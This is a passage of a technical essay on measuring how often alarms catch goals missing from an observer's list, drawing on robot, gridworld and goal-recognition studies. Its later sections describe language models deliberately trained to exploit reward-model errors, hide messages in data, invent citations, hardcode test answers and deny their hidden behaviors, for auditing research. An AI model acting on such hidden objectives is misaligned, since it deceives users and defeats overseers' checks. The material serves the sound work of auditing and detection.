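The four-junction alarm has a 0.4% miss rate because its designer knew which four junctions to watch. An analyst who has not thought of the true goal would not know this. If the experimenters choose the statistic after deciding which goal to hold out, they are measuring an alarm that such an analyst could not have built.

An analyst could try to avoid this problem by checking every possible set of four junctions. There are 4,845 such sets, so with a Bonferroni correction each check would need a p-value of about 0.00001 to be significant. Even four departures out of four have a probability of 0.0001 under the candidate, so no check could ever reach significance.

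A sensible grouping does much better. Suppose the analyst divides the junctions into five groups of four before seeing any moves, perhaps by region of the map, and raises an alarm if any group has three or more departures. If one group coincides with the diagnostic junctions, the miss rate is 5.2% and the false-alarm rate is 1.8%. If the diagnostic junctions are spread over several groups, the check will do worse. A blind test can measure how often an analyst's groups line up with goals the analyst hasn't thought of.

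Whoever chooses the statistic or the situations in which the agents are recorded should therefore not know the held-out goal. The language model in Li and colleagues' CriticAL system works under partly similar conditions, since it proposes statistics without seeing the data or the statistical model's predictions. In the radon example, though, its input included the name of the missing variable. The equivalent mistake here would be to give the analyst a description of the environment that mentions the green gem.

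### A curve over overlap and sample size

The 31% miss rate is for one goal that differs from its nearest rival at one junction in five, over 20 junctions. It changes a great deal with either the share of junctions where the goals differ or the total number of junctions. The table gives miss rates for the alarm on total departures, with the noise rate fixed at 10% and the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under 5%.

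| Share of junctions that are diagnostic | 10 junctions (alarm at 4) | 20 junctions (alarm at 5) | 40 junctions (alarm at 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 1 in 5 | 84% | 31% | 5.2% |

An experimenter could report almost any miss rate from this table by choosing the goals and the length of the recording. More data lower the miss rate a lot in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top row, where the two goals overlap completely. A useful test therefore gives miss rates for a range of overlaps and sample sizes, so an analyst can look up the case closest to their own.

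Testers may be tempted to hold out goals that are easy to notice, which would make the test too easy. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of systems that recognize human actions in video, mentions a similar problem in a test of whether a classifier could reject unknown categories, where the unknown categories were very different from the known ones. On the board, this would be like holding out a goal of walking in circles. An alarm would catch it easily, but the result would be little evidence of how the alarm performs when an analyst has listed red and missed green.

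In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) tested their misfit check more gradually, varying the type and strength of the misfit and tracking how the inference got worse as the misfit grew. They train a neural network on data simulated from the assumed model, so that it compresses each data set into summary numbers with a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. The check flags a misfit if real data produce summaries far outside that distribution. One of their test cases is a model of people's reaction times that leaves out occasional slow responses from mind wandering. The same approach would work for varying the overlap between goals instead of the size of a modeling error.

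### How many goals it takes

If an alarm catches all 14 of 14 held-out goals, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 19%. An alarm with a true miss rate of m catches all 14 with probability (1 − m)¹⁴, which is 5% when m is 19%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 goals without a miss, and getting it below 5% takes 59.

Running each agent many times gives a good estimate of the miss rate for its goal, but adds very little information about goals the experimenters didn't try. Whether the alarm catches a goal depends mostly on how much that goal overlaps with the others on the list, and this is the same in every run. The runs are therefore not independent. If they were, 50 runs for each of the 14 goals with zero misses in all 700 would put the upper bound at 0.4%. Training several copies of an agent on one goal has the same limitation, although the copies at least vary in what they learned.

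The formula also treats the 14 goals as a random sample of the goals an analyst might miss, but the experimenters thought of all 14. A goal that nobody thinks of may be easier to notice because it is stranger than these, or harder to notice because it is close to a familiar one. So 19% is better read as a lower bound on the uncertainty from testing 14 goals.

### How close existing studies come

No study on arXiv or PubMed appears to have used this full design, with held-out goals, matched controls and a reported miss rate, on agents that have goals. This is in large part because researchers in the fields expected to run such a test define the problem in a way that excludes it.

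Goal recognition is the branch of AI planning that infers an agent's goal from part of its plan. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as ranking a finite set of candidate goals that contains the true one. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition assumes this. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns to recognize goals by imitation, also uses a closed list. It leaves goals outside the list to future work, which would need extra tools such as novelty detection.

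Cognitive scientists come closer with a routine check called model recovery. They simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated data set, and count how often they select the model that generated the data. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports a recovery rate of 100% for six models with ten data sets each. By the formula above, ten successes out of ten still allow an error rate of up to 26% for any one model. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), the rates for five models range from 68% to 98%.

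These are all controls as the term is used here, because the generating model stays on the list. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) defines recovery accuracy as the share of simulations in which the best-predicting candidate is the true generator. If the generator were off the list, recovery accuracy would be zero by definition, however well a misfit check worked. Model recovery is still useful preparation because it reveals overlap between models. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), the fullest model often lost to simpler ones whose rules it contained. If a simpler model can beat the true one when both are on the list, it may well fit the data without visible misfit once the true one is removed.

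The standard advice in the field includes a check on absolute fit. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* tells researchers to always simulate the winning model and compare its behavior with the real data. It also warns against using the average probability of the observed choices as an absolute measure, since nobody knows how high that number could be when the choices are partly random. But recommending a check doesn't show how often it fails. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) leaves to further research whether a method can reliably detect that none of the competing models explains the data.

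A few studies leave out the model that generated the data. Klinger and colleagues did so with their models of brain wiring and looked at how the remaining models ranked. *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022) trained a network on simulations from one model of how people make decisions, then tested whether its parameter estimates were still accurate on data from three variants it had not seen. In one case, where the true parameters jumped at three points in time, the estimates just before the first jump were excellent. Neither study ran a check that would warn of a misfit.

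The closest parallel in cognitive science is *AUTO-PSYCH*, by Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026). Their system uses language-model agents to design experiments, criticize models of human judgment and write new ones. The researchers tested it on models of how people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. They removed one of four models from the literature, simulated responses from it, and let the system work with the other three. In each round, a critic agent proposed eight statistics and compared the best current model with the data on each, at a threshold of 5%. The researchers ran this test five times for each removed model. The system consistently ended with a model closer to the removed one than the best of the remaining three was.

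This is a held-out test with a formal check inside it, but Prystawski and colleagues scored how close the final model came to the true one, which measures naming. They do not report how often the critic flagged a misfit, and that rate cannot be inferred from the final score, because another agent writes new models in every round whether or not any statistic is significant. They also ran no controls with the true model left in. Such controls would matter because, if the eight checks were calibrated and independent, at least one would be significant 34% of the time even for a correct model.

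This design also raises a difficulty for other held-out tests. The system picks the pairs of sequences that best distinguish the models already on its list. This is efficient for choosing among those models, but even on pairs where they disagree, the missing model may match one of them. An analyst who selects situations this way may collect few that reveal the missing model, without realizing it.

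Li and colleagues' CriticAL experiment has more of the required parts than any of these, including both true and deficient models. The alarm sounds if the smallest of the 24 corrected p-values is below the threshold, and the miss rate of this single rule can be measured. However, the experiment tests statistical distributions, and it has only three deficient models, each with 20 fresh data sets. By the reasoning about repeated runs, these count as three cases for generalizing to new kinds of misfit, so even a perfect score would allow a miss rate of up to 63%.

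## Robots and simulated agents whose goal was left off the list

Some of the experiments closest to a held-out goal test come from robotics, where experimenters set the goal by telling people how to guide a robot arm. The published results don't include a miss rate, but they do include a clear miss and show what caused it.

### An alarm based on β

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which Bobu and four co-authors published in 2020, a goal is a set of weights θ on a few features of the arm's path, such as its distance from the table. The cost of a path x is θ · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the list of its feature values. People tend to choose paths that cost less:

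P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(x′))

This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to a whole path instead of a single step. Summing over every possible path would take far too long, so the team used 1,500 sample paths. They made each one by drawing random weights and finding a good path for them.

The robot estimates β along with θ, whereas many methods fix β in advance. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every pair of θ and β. The team used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 pairs, all equally likely at the start. Every set of weights has the same overall length. Without this restriction, doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, so nobody could compare β between goals.

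The alarm works as follows. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β. If every one of these values is below a threshold ε, the robot raises a flag:

alarm if, for every θ on the list, the most probable β given θ is less than ε

The robot could then stop and ask the person what she meant, or ignore her input and carry on with its task.

The same rule works on the board with the four gems. The agent's goal is the green gem, which is off the list, and the observer now estimates β instead of setting it to 1. Because all values of β are equally likely at the start, the most probable β is the one that fits the moves best.

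| Moves so far | Best β for red | Best β for blue and for yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 north | no upper limit | 0 |
| 4 north, 1 west | 0.77 | 0 |
| 4 north, 2 west | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 north, 3 west | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 north, 4 west | 0.17 | 0 |

With ε at 0.5, the alarm goes off at the second step west. If green is on the list, the alarm does not go off during this walk, because no step leads away from the green gem and so green's best β never has an upper limit.

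The alarm sounds only if the fit is poor for every θ, so a single candidate that fits well keeps it silent. Suppose we change only the starting square, so that the agent starts halfway up the western edge of the board instead of in the center. It reaches the green gem in four steps north, and each of these steps is also on a shortest path to the red gem. Red therefore fits perfectly, and the alarm misses the held-out goal.

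Bobu's team suggest using a few simulated paths to help choose ε. But in their experiments they looked at how the probability was spread over the 171 pairs and did not count how often a fixed threshold would have raised the flag.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

The team asked twelve people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand, moving a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's list had three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The instruction concerned either one of these features or the distance to the person's body, which was not on the list.

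| Instruction | On the list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | yes | high β for the right goal in 10 of 12 | right goal, with β around 1 |
| Keep close to the table | yes | no clear winner in the example shown | right goal, with fairly high β |
| Keep away from your body | no | low β for every goal in the example shown | even lower β |
| Keep away from your body, from another starting position | no | some confidently read as avoiding the laptop, others with low β for every goal | low β, with the laptop goal slightly ahead |

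The first two rows are controls. In the laptop case, two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. If both of their demonstrations had set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 17%, although with only twelve demonstrations the true rate could be from 2% to 48%. These two demonstrations also lowered the β for all twelve together, which was about 1. The best single demonstration had a β of 100, the top of the scale.

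The table case shows a less obvious source of false alarms. The robot added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path by that measure drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt natural. They were doing what the experimenters asked, and the goal was on the list, but the robot measured closeness to the table differently than they did. Twelve demonstrations were still enough to identify the goal, but a check run on each person separately might have raised a false alarm for several of them.

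In the third row, the goal is missing and the method works as its designers hoped. The robot has low confidence in every goal on its list, and combining the demonstrations lowers it further. But the team reports only one example and the combined result, not twelve separate results, so the row doesn't give a miss rate even for this one goal.

### A miss caused by the starting position

The last row differs from the third only in the starting position. From there, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it well away from the laptop. In the example that Bobu's team show from the people who took such paths, the robot gives a high β to the goal of avoiding the laptop. The alarm would not have gone off, even though the robot inferred the wrong goal. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and in the example from that group β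 was low for every goal.

The two groups appear in a plot, but the text doesn't give their sizes, so the share of misses is unknown. Even an exact count would be hard to generalize, because the share depends on where the laptop stood relative to the person, just as on the board it depends on where the agent starts. In the terms of the held-out test, the first starting position created a diagnostic situation for everyone, while the second did so only for people who happened to pass near the laptop.

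Bobu's team call this result a limitation, but a reasonable one, because the robot either finds a goal that lets it do the task using another feature or has low confidence. That defense holds as long as the laptop stays where it is. If someone moves the laptop, a robot that has learned to avoid it may carry the coffee past the person, who never cared about the laptop.

Combining all twelve demonstrations brought β back down, because the people who ignored the laptop contradicted the wrong goal. The team conclude that more, and more varied, data will eventually expose a missing goal. Variety mattered more than quantity here, since if all twelve people had avoided the laptop, combining their paths would have made the robot more certain of the wrong goal. Combining demonstrations also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which was true in the experiment because they were all given the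 same instruction. A robot in someone's kitchen may have only one person's demonstrations, all from the same starting position.

### Why a difference in averages is not a miss rate

A person can also correct the arm with a push while it is moving. The robot then has to respond almost immediately, so the team replaced the full calculation with a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight the model gives to human effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the actual push has a squared size of 10. If u* has a squared size of 9.5, β̂ is 7, and the robot concludes that the person wanted roughly the effect the push had. If u* has a squared size of 2, β̂ is 0.44, and the robot concludes that much of her effort was unnecessary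 for that effect, so she probably wanted something else.

The team applied this to the pushes that Bobu and colleagues had recorded from twelve people for their 2018 paper, with the relevant feature either on or off the robot's list. On average, β̂ was higher when the feature was on the list (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

This p-value makes it unlikely that the difference arose by chance, but the F statistic is compatible with both a good alarm and a nearly useless one. Suppose the two kinds of push gave two bell curves of equal width, with the same number of independent measurements in each. An F of 9.91 would then mean that the averages were only about 0.28 standard deviations apart, and an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 91% of the unexplained pushes. In the real data, though, the values for unexplained pushes bunch up near zero, while those for explained pushes are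 higher on average and widely spread, so an alarm might do much better.

The 521 in the result also makes the experiment look larger than it was. The team scored the same pushes repeatedly, with different features on the list. All the pushes came from twelve people, and the team had only three goals to hold out.

The team had nearly everything needed to calculate a miss rate. They knew which pushes the robot's list could explain, and for each feature they fitted one curve to the β̂ values of explained pushes and another to those of unexplained pushes. The robot can use these curves to estimate the probability that a new push is explained. If the alarm sounds whenever β̂ is below a threshold, the miss rate is the share of the unexplained curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the explained curve below it. The 2018 and 2020 papers both plot the curves, but neither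 reports these rates.

They used the curves for a different purpose in a further experiment, in which twelve participants with no experience of the robot corrected it while it learned. The robot carried a cup too high above the table in two of the four tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the feature that the participant wanted to correct. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, while the other learned less from pushes that were less likely to be explained ones.

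Regret was measured as the difference in features between the path the robot took and the one it should have taken. The cautious version had lower regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but the versions did not differ significantly when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious version, although they did not find it better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

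The lower regret is decent evidence that β̂ carries useful information about missing features. But the cautious robot never has to decide whether a goal is missing. It can assign a 60% chance that its list explains a push, learn somewhat less from that push and do better on average. An analyst checking whether the list is complete has to turn the 60% into a yes or a no, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that answer would be wrong.

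### Walkers heading somewhere the robot doesn't know about

Fisac and colleagues also measured the consequences for a robot moving near people. They recorded 16 people walking in three settings, 48 trajectories in total. In one setting, each person walked to two destinations on the robot's list and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The researchers replayed the recordings to a simulated four-rotor drone, which had to cross the same space without hitting the walker. One version of the drone kept estimating β, a second fixed it at 0.05, and a third fixed it at 10.

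All three versions kept a similar minimum distance from the walkers, and the one that estimated β arrived several seconds sooner than the others. When the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, estimating β also helped the drone keep its distance from them.

Distance and travel time don't measure how often β fell when the walker turned toward the unlisted destination. A drone may fail to detect the turn and still stay well clear of the walker, because the walker never came near its route. It may also detect the turn at once and lose time on a detour.

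The recordings would still make a good held-out test. The first two legs of each walk could serve as controls and the third as the held-out run, with the same person walking in the same room. The miss rate would be the share of the 16 final legs on which β never fell below the threshold. It would cover only one held-out goal, but the control legs would provide a matching false-alarm rate.

Fisac and colleagues assume that β can change during a walk, so older steps gradually lose their influence on the estimate. A misfit alarm might borrow this feature too. Without it, a minute of predictable behavior would keep the estimate of β high even after the person headed somewhere unexpected.

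Forgetting can backfire if the observer also forgets what the early steps revealed about the goal. On the board, the four steps west fit blue perfectly on their own, since the blue gem lies to the south-west. An observer who has forgotten the four steps north therefore gives blue a β with no upper limit, and the alarm does not go off. An observer who remembers them finds no goal with a β above 0.17.

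### A missing goal or a misplaced laptop

A low β can also come from a wrong assumption about how people behave, and Bobu's team acknowledge that their method cannot tell this from a missing goal. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish a missing goal from a feature that the robot learned in one setting but that fails in another.

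Suppose a robot learned to keep away from a laptop that was always in the same place. It may have learned to avoid that part of the table rather than the laptop itself. If so, when someone moves the laptop, the robot's features can't explain a push away from the new position, and β is low. If the robot treats this as a sign of a missing feature, it will ask for lessons and learn a second laptop feature. Lourenço and colleagues warn that its list of features could keep growing this way and lead to further errors.

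Their method adds a second test after β comes out low.

1. The robot works out how far the object has moved.
2. It shifts its own path and the corrected path by the same amount, as if the object were still in its old place.
3. It recomputes β for each of its features on the shifted paths.
4. If β is now high for some feature, the robot concludes that this feature belongs to the moved object, and updates it.
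5. If β is still low for all of them, it concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

One test of this used a simulated arm with one feature for the distance to a laptop and another for the distance to a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero before and after the push, so neither could explain it. On the shifted paths, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero. The robot correctly attributed the push to the moved laptop.

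This is useful for a misfit alarm because it removes one kind of false alarm. But in the demonstration, the feature was on the list all along. The last step is the one that matters for a held-out goal, and the experiments don't include a feature that was really missing. The second test could also cause misses. If a person pushes the arm away from a new object that the robot has no feature for, the shifted paths may happen to fit an old feature, and the robot will adjust that feature instead of asking. Lourenço and colleagues give no error rates, and they note that someone has to tune the boundary between a low and a high β beforehand.

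### Testing a hypothesis about a simulated agent

With simulated agents, experimenters can run thousands of trials and know the truth in each. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) used such agents to test a misfit check for interactions in which several agents act at once. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) dates the check to 2015. Both the survey and *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) start from the problem that a posterior only ranks the listed behaviors.

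The check takes a single hypothesis, which gives a probability for each action the other agent might take next, given everything that has happened so far.

1. After each real action, the observer draws an imaginary action from the hypothesis for the same moment.
2. A score function rates how well a series of actions fits the hypothesis. One such function divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the likeliest action, and averages the results.
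3. The test statistic is the difference between the scores of the real series and the imaginary one, averaged over time.
4. The observer draws many more imaginary series, 50 in most of the experiments, to learn how large this difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true.
5. If the observed difference is too unusual, with a p-value below 0.01, the observer rejects the hypothesis.

Each prediction uses only earlier actions, so the check, like splitting the green walk by time, avoids much of the reuse of the same data to both fit and test the model.

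To avoid a difficult calculation in the last step, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the standard p-value with the height of the fitted curve at the observed difference, divided by the curve's maximum height. For a normal distribution, this ratio falls below 0.01 only beyond about 3.03 standard deviations from the mean, which happens 0.24% of the time. The alarm is therefore stricter than a standard test with a 1% threshold, so it produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

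In their first experiment, the agents' behavior had no structure. At every step, an agent chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with randomly generated probabilities. The researchers ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the true hypothesis and half with a wrong one. For most score functions, the check was right close to 100% of the time, whether the hypothesis was true or wrong.

The exception was a score function that compares how often the agent takes each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicts it. Over a long run, all these random agents take every action about equally often, so they look the same by this measure, and the check missed most of the wrong hypotheses. This is the same mistake as counting steps north on the board. Adding either of the other two score functions fixed the problem, although one of the combinations took much longer to reject a wrong hypothesis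 when there were more actions.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's percentages are the share of time steps at which the check gave the right answer, so a high percentage doesn't mean the check works on short recordings. A check that took 500 steps to reject a wrong hypothesis and then kept rejecting it would score 95% over 10,000 steps, but it would never reject that hypothesis in a recording of 100 steps.

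### Differences that never show

The second experiment used agents that respond to each other. They played 78 different two-player games, with two actions per player and ten interactions per game. Some agents followed decision trees, some used neural networks to set the probabilities of their actions, and a third kind combined fixed and random elements. The researchers produced the trees and networks by simulated evolution.

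The check still did well when the hypothesis was true, but its results for wrong hypotheses were mixed. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy present these results as bar charts without exact figures. Better score functions would not have helped, since every combination they tried gave the same results.

They traced the problem to what the observer can see. In a decision tree, each branch specifies what the agent will do if the other player acts a certain way. If the other player never acts that way, the agent never uses that branch. A hypothesis that is wrong only about that branch therefore makes perfect predictions, so no check of the recorded actions can find the error.

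The researchers then had the other player act at random, so that the agents visited more of their branches. Accuracy on wrong hypotheses improved significantly, especially for the decision trees. This result is particularly useful for designing misfit alarms because it shows that changing the situation can lower the miss rate when changing the statistic does not. An analyst who can only watch an agent may have a much higher miss rate than one who can also test it in new situations.

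Accuracy remained fairly low for the neural networks. Random actions may not explore their behavior well enough, and some pairs of different networks chose their actions with almost the same probabilities. Failing to tell such a pair apart is mostly harmless, because the wrong hypothesis is nearly right. It still counts as an error, so the measured error rate overstates how often the check missed something important.

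In another respect, the experiment was easier than a held-out goal test. Its wrong hypothesis was chosen at random, whereas an analyst with a list of goals ends up with whichever fits best. A check can signal that the true goal is missing from the list only if it rejects every candidate. If it rejects each wrong candidate 95% of the time, independently of the others, it rejects all of three candidates 86% of the time, but all of 19, the number on the robot arm's list, only 38% of the time. Real candidates are tested against the same recording, so their rejections tend to coincide and the drop would be smaller, but a longer list still makes a missing goal harder to detect.

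### Goal recognition with a closed list

Goal recognition research has many simulated agents with known goals, but the standard task assumes a closed list of candidate goals, as *GRAIL* acknowledges. *GRAIL*'s recognizer always returns the highest-scoring goal, however low its score.

*GRAIL* does address a common cause of false alarms. Many recognizers assume that agents plan efficiently, so they treat habits and detours as noise. *GRAIL* learns a policy for each goal from examples of agents pursuing it, so the policy captures their habits too. In one test, an agent on a nine-by-nine grid turned left and right before every action without changing its route. A check based on efficient planning might well mistake these turns for evidence of a missing goal. With six goals on the list and 30% of the route visible, the simplest version of *GRAIL* had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared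 with 0.57 for a recognizer based on rewards.

Learning from examples cannot help in the same way with an unlisted goal, because there are no examples of agents pursuing it. However, the system already scores each listed goal by the average squared difference between the agent's actions and those the goal's policy would have chosen, with the sign reversed. This score measures absolute fit, so an analyst could flag a possible missing goal whenever the best score on the list is too low.

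Testing such an alarm would take little extra work. Each goal has its own policy, so leaving a goal off the list only means ignoring one policy, without retraining the others. The simplest version takes about five seconds of training per goal. The experimenters also made the example routes by hand, so they know which goal each one leads to, and routes kept out of training could serve as controls. But the grid has only six goals, so even if the alarm caught each one when it was left out, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 39%.

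## Planting an objective in a language model and confirming it took hold

Experimenters have to train an objective into a language model and then check that the training worked, because they can't write the objective in code as they can for a simulated agent.

### A model that tries to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report the most thorough check so far in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They say that a model has an objective if it acts as though it were pursuing that objective in many kinds of situation, including ones outside its training. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, and it allows the model to have other objectives too.

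Companies train chatbots partly by having a second model, called a reward model, score their answers in imitation of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about those mistakes might learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues built a model with a planted objective, which is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

1. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor.
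2. A language model wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. The researchers trained another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the documents. This is synthetic document fine-tuning, which plants something in a model through documents that describe it.
3. They then trained the model on about 74,000 chat answers, many of which exploited one or more of 47 of the errors. They removed every conversation in which any of the other five could have applied. One of the five was a preference for color words in Spanish answers, so they removed all the Spanish answers.
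4. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting the 47 errors and to penalize it heavily for mentioning them.

After the second step, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about the made-up study. It assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers, compared with 42% for the original Haiku. To measure behavior, they calculated how often the model exploited an error in responses where that error could apply.

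| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on chat answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because, for example, some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

### Why the held-out errors are evidence of a goal

The rise in the first column could come from 47 new habits alone. Such habits can't explain the rise in the second, because training never rewarded the model for exploiting those five errors. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a shorter post with the same title as the paper, explains that nothing links the 52 behaviors except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. A model that adds chocolate to recipes out of habit has no reason to put a color word in a Spanish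 answer. The test serves the same purpose as moving the red gem to a different corner of the board to see whether the agent follows it.

The second row of the table shows almost no change after training on the documents alone, which is evidence against the explanation that the documents by themselves made the model imitate the behaviors they describe. Another possible explanation is that training on 47 odd behaviors made the model odd in general. To test this, Marks and colleagues repeated the chat training and reinforcement learning without the documents, and the resulting models exploited reward-model errors much less. They also repeated the full procedure with two other choices of five held-out errors and got similar results.

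Another test used errors that were in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as favoring code blocks. They then asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer exploited the error. A model that follows suggestions might also do this, so they ran the same test with articles about the preferences of four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers, and subtracted the average rate for those groups. The difference was close to zero before the chat training and rose during the rest of the training.

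This is good evidence of a goal, but the model pursues it weakly. It exploits the held-out errors in fewer than half of the responses where it could, and the original model did so in 17%. An analyst would therefore need a fair number of relevant responses to notice the goal. Suppose the analyst checks 20 responses where a held-out error applies and raises an alarm if seven or more contain an exploit. If the responses are independent, the false-alarm rate is 4.1% and the miss rate is 13%. With only ten responses and a threshold of five, the miss rate is 50%. Even these figures assume that the analyst knows which responses to count.

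The bigger limitation for a held-out goal test is that this is a single objective.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of models for testing auditing tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. They planted each behavior in two ways.

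- Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that show the behavior. For each behavior, the team used 6,000 transcripts: 3,000 from scenarios written to test for the behavior and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The scenarios included borderline cases where the behavior should not appear, so that the model would learn when to hold back.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 documents per behavior, describing fictional evaluations in which researchers had seen PRISM-4 behave that way.

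They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One used only examples of acceptable replies to interrogation. The other, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviors, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

The two planting methods overlap. The training against confession included 1,000 transcripts that demonstrate the behavior, to stop the model from losing it, so even the models that learned from documents saw some demonstrations.

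An automated system wrote 50 scenarios that should bring out a given behavior. A language model scored each of the tested model's responses from 0 to 10, and the behavior's strength was the share of responses that scored 5 or more. All 56 models scored higher on this measure than the original Llama.

Together, the 56 results leave little doubt that the training worked in general. They are weaker evidence about any one model, because a model only had to score higher than the original, and 50 scenarios is a small sample. If 10 of the 50 responses show the behavior, the true rate could be from 10% to 34%. The same system also produced both the scenarios and the training transcripts, so models trained on transcripts were tested on situations much like those in their training.

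Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a test like the one with the five held-out errors, so it is unclear whether the behaviors they planted in their models reflect goals. For some behaviors, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, it is hard to say what the goal would be. Researchers can still use these models to test a misfit alarm, as long as the candidate set lists behaviors rather than goals.

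### Seven of thirteen

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter check. They wanted to try out a new auditing method on AuditBench models, and first screened the models to make sure the behaviors were there. They registered two criteria in advance:

- on prompts designed to trigger the behavior, the model must show it more than 50% of the time;
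- the model's rate must exceed the original model's by a clear margin, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models they screened met both.

| Planted behavior | Result of the screen |
|---|---|
| Is skeptical of specific AI regulations | passed |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | passed |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | passed |
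| Invents citations about AI safety | passed |
| Encourages users to become attached to it | passed |
| Defends the dignity of objects | passed |
| Hardcodes answers to impossible programming tasks | passed |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data | failed |
| Defers to users who are wrong | failed |
| Flatters the user | failed |
| Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit | failed |
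| Subtly favors Russia's interests | failed |
| Subtly promotes itself | failed |
| Becomes more and more peppy | not screened |

Kane and colleagues screened versions of Qwen3-14B, a model about a fifth the size of the Llama model, in which Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the same behaviors using the same methods and data. They screened one version per behavior, always the one trained with transcript distillation followed by KTO. The result therefore isn't direct evidence about the 56 Llama models, about models that learned from documents, or about the other kind of training against confession, and it doesn't show that about half of the 56 are faulty. But Sheshadri and colleagues had checked the Qwen models with their own strength measure and found that they displayed the behaviors. Six still failed the stricter check, so passing the first check doesn't guarantee that a behavior was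 planted strongly in the Llama models either.

Failing the screen doesn't prove that a behavior is absent. A model can fail even if it shows the behavior 40% of the time, or 70% of the time when the original model already shows it 60% of the time. The scoring may also have been too strict for some behaviors. AuditBench describes the planted flattery as sensible and appropriate, but the judge in the screen looked for unwarranted praise of poor work. The planted loyalty to Russia is a subtle preference, but the judge scored any balanced answer with a neutral conclusion as zero.

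Kane and colleagues' main experiment also gives some evidence on whether the seven successfully planted behaviors are more than narrow habits. They trained each of the seven models, and the original Qwen3-14B, on 200 examples of a related behavior, letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. When that share was 10% to 20%, the models with a planted behavior learned the related one more readily than the original did. For example, the model with planted skepticism about AI laws more easily learned to dismiss internal safety checks. Planting a behavior had apparently affected more than that exact behavior. This is weaker evidence of a goal than Marks and colleagues have, because their model exploited new errors without further training.

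### What a failed plant does to the miss rate

Suppose experimenters measure an alarm's miss rate on all 13 screened models. For each model, they leave the planted behavior off the list of candidates but keep "an ordinary model with no hidden behavior" on it. If the planting failed completely, that candidate is correct and the alarm should not go off, but the experimenters will wrongly count its failure to do so as a miss.

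Suppose the alarm has a 30% miss rate on the seven models that passed the screen and a 5% false-alarm rate. The effect of removing the other six models depends on why they failed the screen. Some may have no planted behavior at all, while others may have a real but subtle behavior that the alarm misses 80% of the time.

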